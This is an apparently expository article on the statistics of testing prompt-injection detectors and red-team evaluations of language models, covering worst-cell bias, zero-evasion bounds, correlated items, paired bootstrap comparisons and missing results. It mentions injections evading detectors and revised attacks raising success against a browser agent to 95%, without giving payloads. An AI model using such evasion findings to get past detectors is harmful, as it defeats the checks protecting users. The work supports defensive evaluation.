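The worst-cell rate doesn't depend on the mix, but it has a bias of its own. Suppose a detector's true evasion rate is exactly 10% in each of 20 cells, and the evaluator tests 50 items per cell. By chance, some cells will show 6% and others 14%. The evaluator reports the highest, which on average is about 18.5% if the results in different cells are independent. With five cells it would be about 15%, and with 20 cells of 500 items each, about 12.6%. If $\hat r_j$ is the observed rate in cell $j$ and $r_j$ the true one, then

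$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \hat r_j\big] \;\ge\; \max_j r_j.$$

The cell average and the union don't have this bias, because both are plain means over items.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same effect in measures of how much a classifier's accuracy differs between groups of people. They divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 groups. Measures based on the best and worst groups exaggerated the true differences, and the exaggeration grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous.

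The bootstrap, the usual way of calculating an interval, doesn't help. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples, with replacement, from the data. Each new sample adds random variation to rates that already contain some, which pushes the extremes further apart. When Lum and colleagues gave every group the same true accuracy, the ordinary 95% bootstrap interval for the variance between groups missed the true value in all 1,000 simulations. Their correction fixes the interval for the variance, but it doesn't apply to a maximum.

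A simple remedy is to use half of the items to find the worst cell and the other half to measure its rate. In the example with 20 equal cells, this gives the true rate of 10% on average. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a comparison of such corrections for experiments, warns that splitting widens the interval and may select the wrong winner. Swapping the two halves and averaging the results recovers some of the lost precision.

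Selecting the wrong cell after splitting the items can cause a larger error than the bias that splitting is meant to remove. Suppose one of the 20 cells has a true rate of 20% and the rest have a true rate of 10%. With 25 items per cell in the first half, the evaluator picks the right cell only about 38% of the time, so the estimate from the second half averages about 14%. The maximum without splitting, using all 50 items per cell, averages about 22%, which is much closer to the true 20%. Splitting is a poor choice for small tests in which one cell may be much worse than the others. Testing the most suspicious cells again on new items is safer.

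Other methods use all the data at once. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) builds a joint confidence region for all the candidates and uses it to get the interval for the top-scoring one. The correction is smaller when few candidates are close to the top. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add a controlled amount of randomness to the selection and account for it in the interval. They list top-ranked models on leaderboards as one application.

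Attacks that nobody tried bias the result in the opposite direction, but an evaluator can't assume that the two errors cancel. In the examples above, chance adds between two and nine points to the maximum, while revising the injections raised the success rate against one browser agent from under 1% to 95%. More items per cell reduce the error from chance but not the error from missing attacks. Adding cells brings in new attacks but also makes a high rate by chance more likely.

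### What zero observed evasions can show

If a detector's true evasion rate is $p$, the chance that it catches all of $n$ independent items is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 300 items evades the classifier, the upper bound on its true evasion rate is about 1%. This approximation is called the rule of three, and the FIDO Alliance's biometric requirements include a table based on it. By the same formula, the 0% attack success rate Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%, if the scenarios are independent and representative.

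The bound applies only to the kind of item tested. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. For a detector, this means asking how strong the attacks were.

A claim about 20 cells at once needs stronger evidence, because each of the 20 bounds has its own chance of being wrong. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that works for any error level. Dividing the 5% among 20 cells leaves 0.25% for each, and

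$$n = \frac{\ln 0.0025}{\ln 0.99} \approx 600.$$

The evaluator therefore needs about 600 items in each cell, or 12,000 results in all, to bound every cell at 1%.

If the same 300 items go through all 20 cells of a complete table and none evades in any cell, the union rate is zero in 300, so its upper bound is about 1%. No cell's rate can be higher than the union rate, so the same bound covers all 20 cells with half as many results. This works only if there are no evasions anywhere in the table.

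### An audit of test sizes

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July 2026 by Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, applies this arithmetic to tests in which a language model receives harmful requests. Kaur compares two hypotheses: the model produces harmful output at a rate $p$, or at half that rate. If none of $n$ independent prompts succeeds, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

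$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

Someone who initially thinks the two hypotheses equally likely might test 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench, and find no harmful outputs. If the higher rate is 1%, this result lowers that hypothesis's probability from 50% to 7%. If the higher rate is 0.1%, the probability falls only to 44%. The table shows how many prompts, all without a harmful output, different claims require.

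| Claim | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds of this rate, against half of it, fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur concludes that ordinary benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones. Seven of eight test suites have the 299 prompts needed to bound a rate at 1%, but even the largest, with 2,100, has too few for 0.1%. Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding the rate of one. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 per model, the chance is about 23%.

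The audit covers only test sizes. Kaur assumes the harm rates, and two of the eight suites don't measure harmful output. One tests whether models refuse safe requests, and the other is a multiple-choice quiz. She also reviewed nine developers' disclosures and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total. None of the developers reported how strongly results for related prompts were correlated. She calls this review preliminary, and the newest of the nine documents is from May 2025.

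She reports that at a rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. As the paper acknowledges, a single harmful output also favours a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because about three harmful outputs would be expected at 0.5% and about five at 1%. A clean result favours the lower rate more strongly.

In an adaptive attack, an expert might send a hundred prompts, basing each on the last answer. Kaur counts this as one trial because the prompts aren't independent. One such campaign can still be informative. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A campaign that succeeds against nearly every model, safe or not, is much less informative. Estimating these rates requires trying the same procedure on a model known to be unsafe, and few developers report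 such a test.

### A hundred items in twenty cells

An evaluator who runs 100 items through 20 cells has 2,000 results, but they are not 2,000 independent tests. An injection that evades the detector in HTML is more likely than average to evade it in Markdown too. If each item has $m$ results and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the effective number of independent results is approximately

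$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

The table shows the effect on a cell average of 20%.

| Correlation within items | Effective number of results | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 18.2% to 21.8% |
| 0.1 | 690 | 17.0% to 23.0% |
| 0.5 | 190 | 14.3% to 25.7% |
| 1 | 100 | 12.2% to 27.8% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the interval is more than three times as wide as it would be for independent tests. Adding cells would hardly narrow it. Using 200 cells per item would raise the effective number of tests only from 190 to 199, whereas doubling the number of items would double that number.

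In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured how correlation between versions of the same question affects the standard error on MGSM, a test of 250 mathematics problems, each given in ten languages. This is much like testing one item in ten combinations of attack method and input channel. Allowing for the correlation raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the same adjustment tripled the standard error.

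The effect is sometimes small. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a comparison of models' research proposals, grouped related comparisons, which widened its intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the ranking. But the problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

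### Comparing two detectors

A sound comparison runs both detectors on the same items in the same cells, with thresholds fixed in advance, and keeps every individual result. The evaluator can then calculate an interval for the difference with a bootstrap that resamples whole items:

1. Draw as many items as the test contains, at random and with replacement. Each item brings along all its results, for both detectors and every cell.
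2. Calculate the cell average, worst-cell rate and union for each detector from this sample, and subtract one detector's figures from the other's.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. For each measure, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Drawing whole items keeps correlated results together, and using the same draw for both detectors preserves the pairing. Suppose that, of 100 items, 28 evade both detectors, 12 evade only A and two evade only B. The union evasion rate is then 40% for A and 30% for B, and the paired 95% interval for the difference is 3 to 17 points, so the data favour B. Treating the two tests as unrelated would give an interval of −3 to 23 points, and the detectors' separate intervals, 30% to 50% and 21% to 39%, overlap. Shire and Kim publish a bootstrap interval for each detector separately, which is useful but can't replace an interval for the difference. *Measuring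 all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the general point that one error bar per model isn't enough to compare every pair on a leaderboard.

If several items come from the same source, the evaluator should draw whole sources. In Liu and colleagues' collection, the same injected text appears in eight screenshots, so the unit to draw is the text. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a test of models against social engineering, draws whole families of scenarios with all their variants and uses the same draws for every model. It has only 20 families, and its intervals describe variation among those families, not how the models would do in real use. Having very few units can also make the bootstrap unstable. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which has 20 items with 84 outputs each, one test of a rare outcome gave a p-value of 0.025 by the standard formula and 0.18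 by the bootstrap.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proves that resampling whole items gives valid intervals for means when there are enough independent items. This covers the cell average and the union but not the worst-cell rate. Chance raises the observed worst-cell rate more for a detector with many similar cells than for one with a single clear weakness. For the two invented detectors above, the true worst-cell rates are 10% and 20%, but the expected observed rates are 18.5% and about 22%, so a gap of ten points shrinks to about three. To compare worst-cell rates, it is better to select each detector's worst cell on one set of items and measure it on a large new set.

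The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates paired and clustered comparisons directly from the output of two common evaluation programs. Bootstrap intervals of this kind don't account for attack methods outside the test, because the bootstrap resamples items but keeps the same cells.

### Missing cells

Some items lack a result in some cells because a run crashed, the detector gave no answer, or the item couldn't be converted to that format. An item that evades detection in any tested cell counts toward the union regardless of its missing results. An item with no observed evasion and at least one missing result is undecided.

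Suppose 60 of 100 items have results in all four cells, and 18 of them evade in at least one. The other 40 items each lack one result, and 10 of these items evade in one of their three tested cells. The union is at least 28%, if every missing result would have been a catch, and at most 58%, if every one would have been an evasion. Using only the 60 complete items gives 30%, which is a fair estimate only if the missing results are unrelated to how hard the items are to detect.

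Software that stores a missing result as 0 reports the 28% as if it were exact. This favours the detector that fails to answer more often. The evaluator should publish the number of missing results in each cell, the reasons for them, and the lower and upper limits of the union. A cell with no valid results has no rate, and *Beyond Detection* rightly reports such cases as undefined instead of zero.

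The range of possible evasion rates can be very wide. On the HTML pages in BrowseSafe++, Claude Fable 5.1's evasion rate is about 6% if every refusal blocks the page and 48% if every refusal lets it through. Here the agent's developer can resolve the uncertainty by deciding what happens after a refusal.

Discarding incomplete items gives a full table but changes which attacks it covers. Chen and colleagues kept a page only if its injection survived in all four formats and its clean copy passed as harmless. This check removed 30% of the pages from live websites but only 5% of those from their older collection. Their rates therefore describe only injections that survive conversion, and an attack that exists only in a source-code comment or only in an image is likely to be missing from the test.
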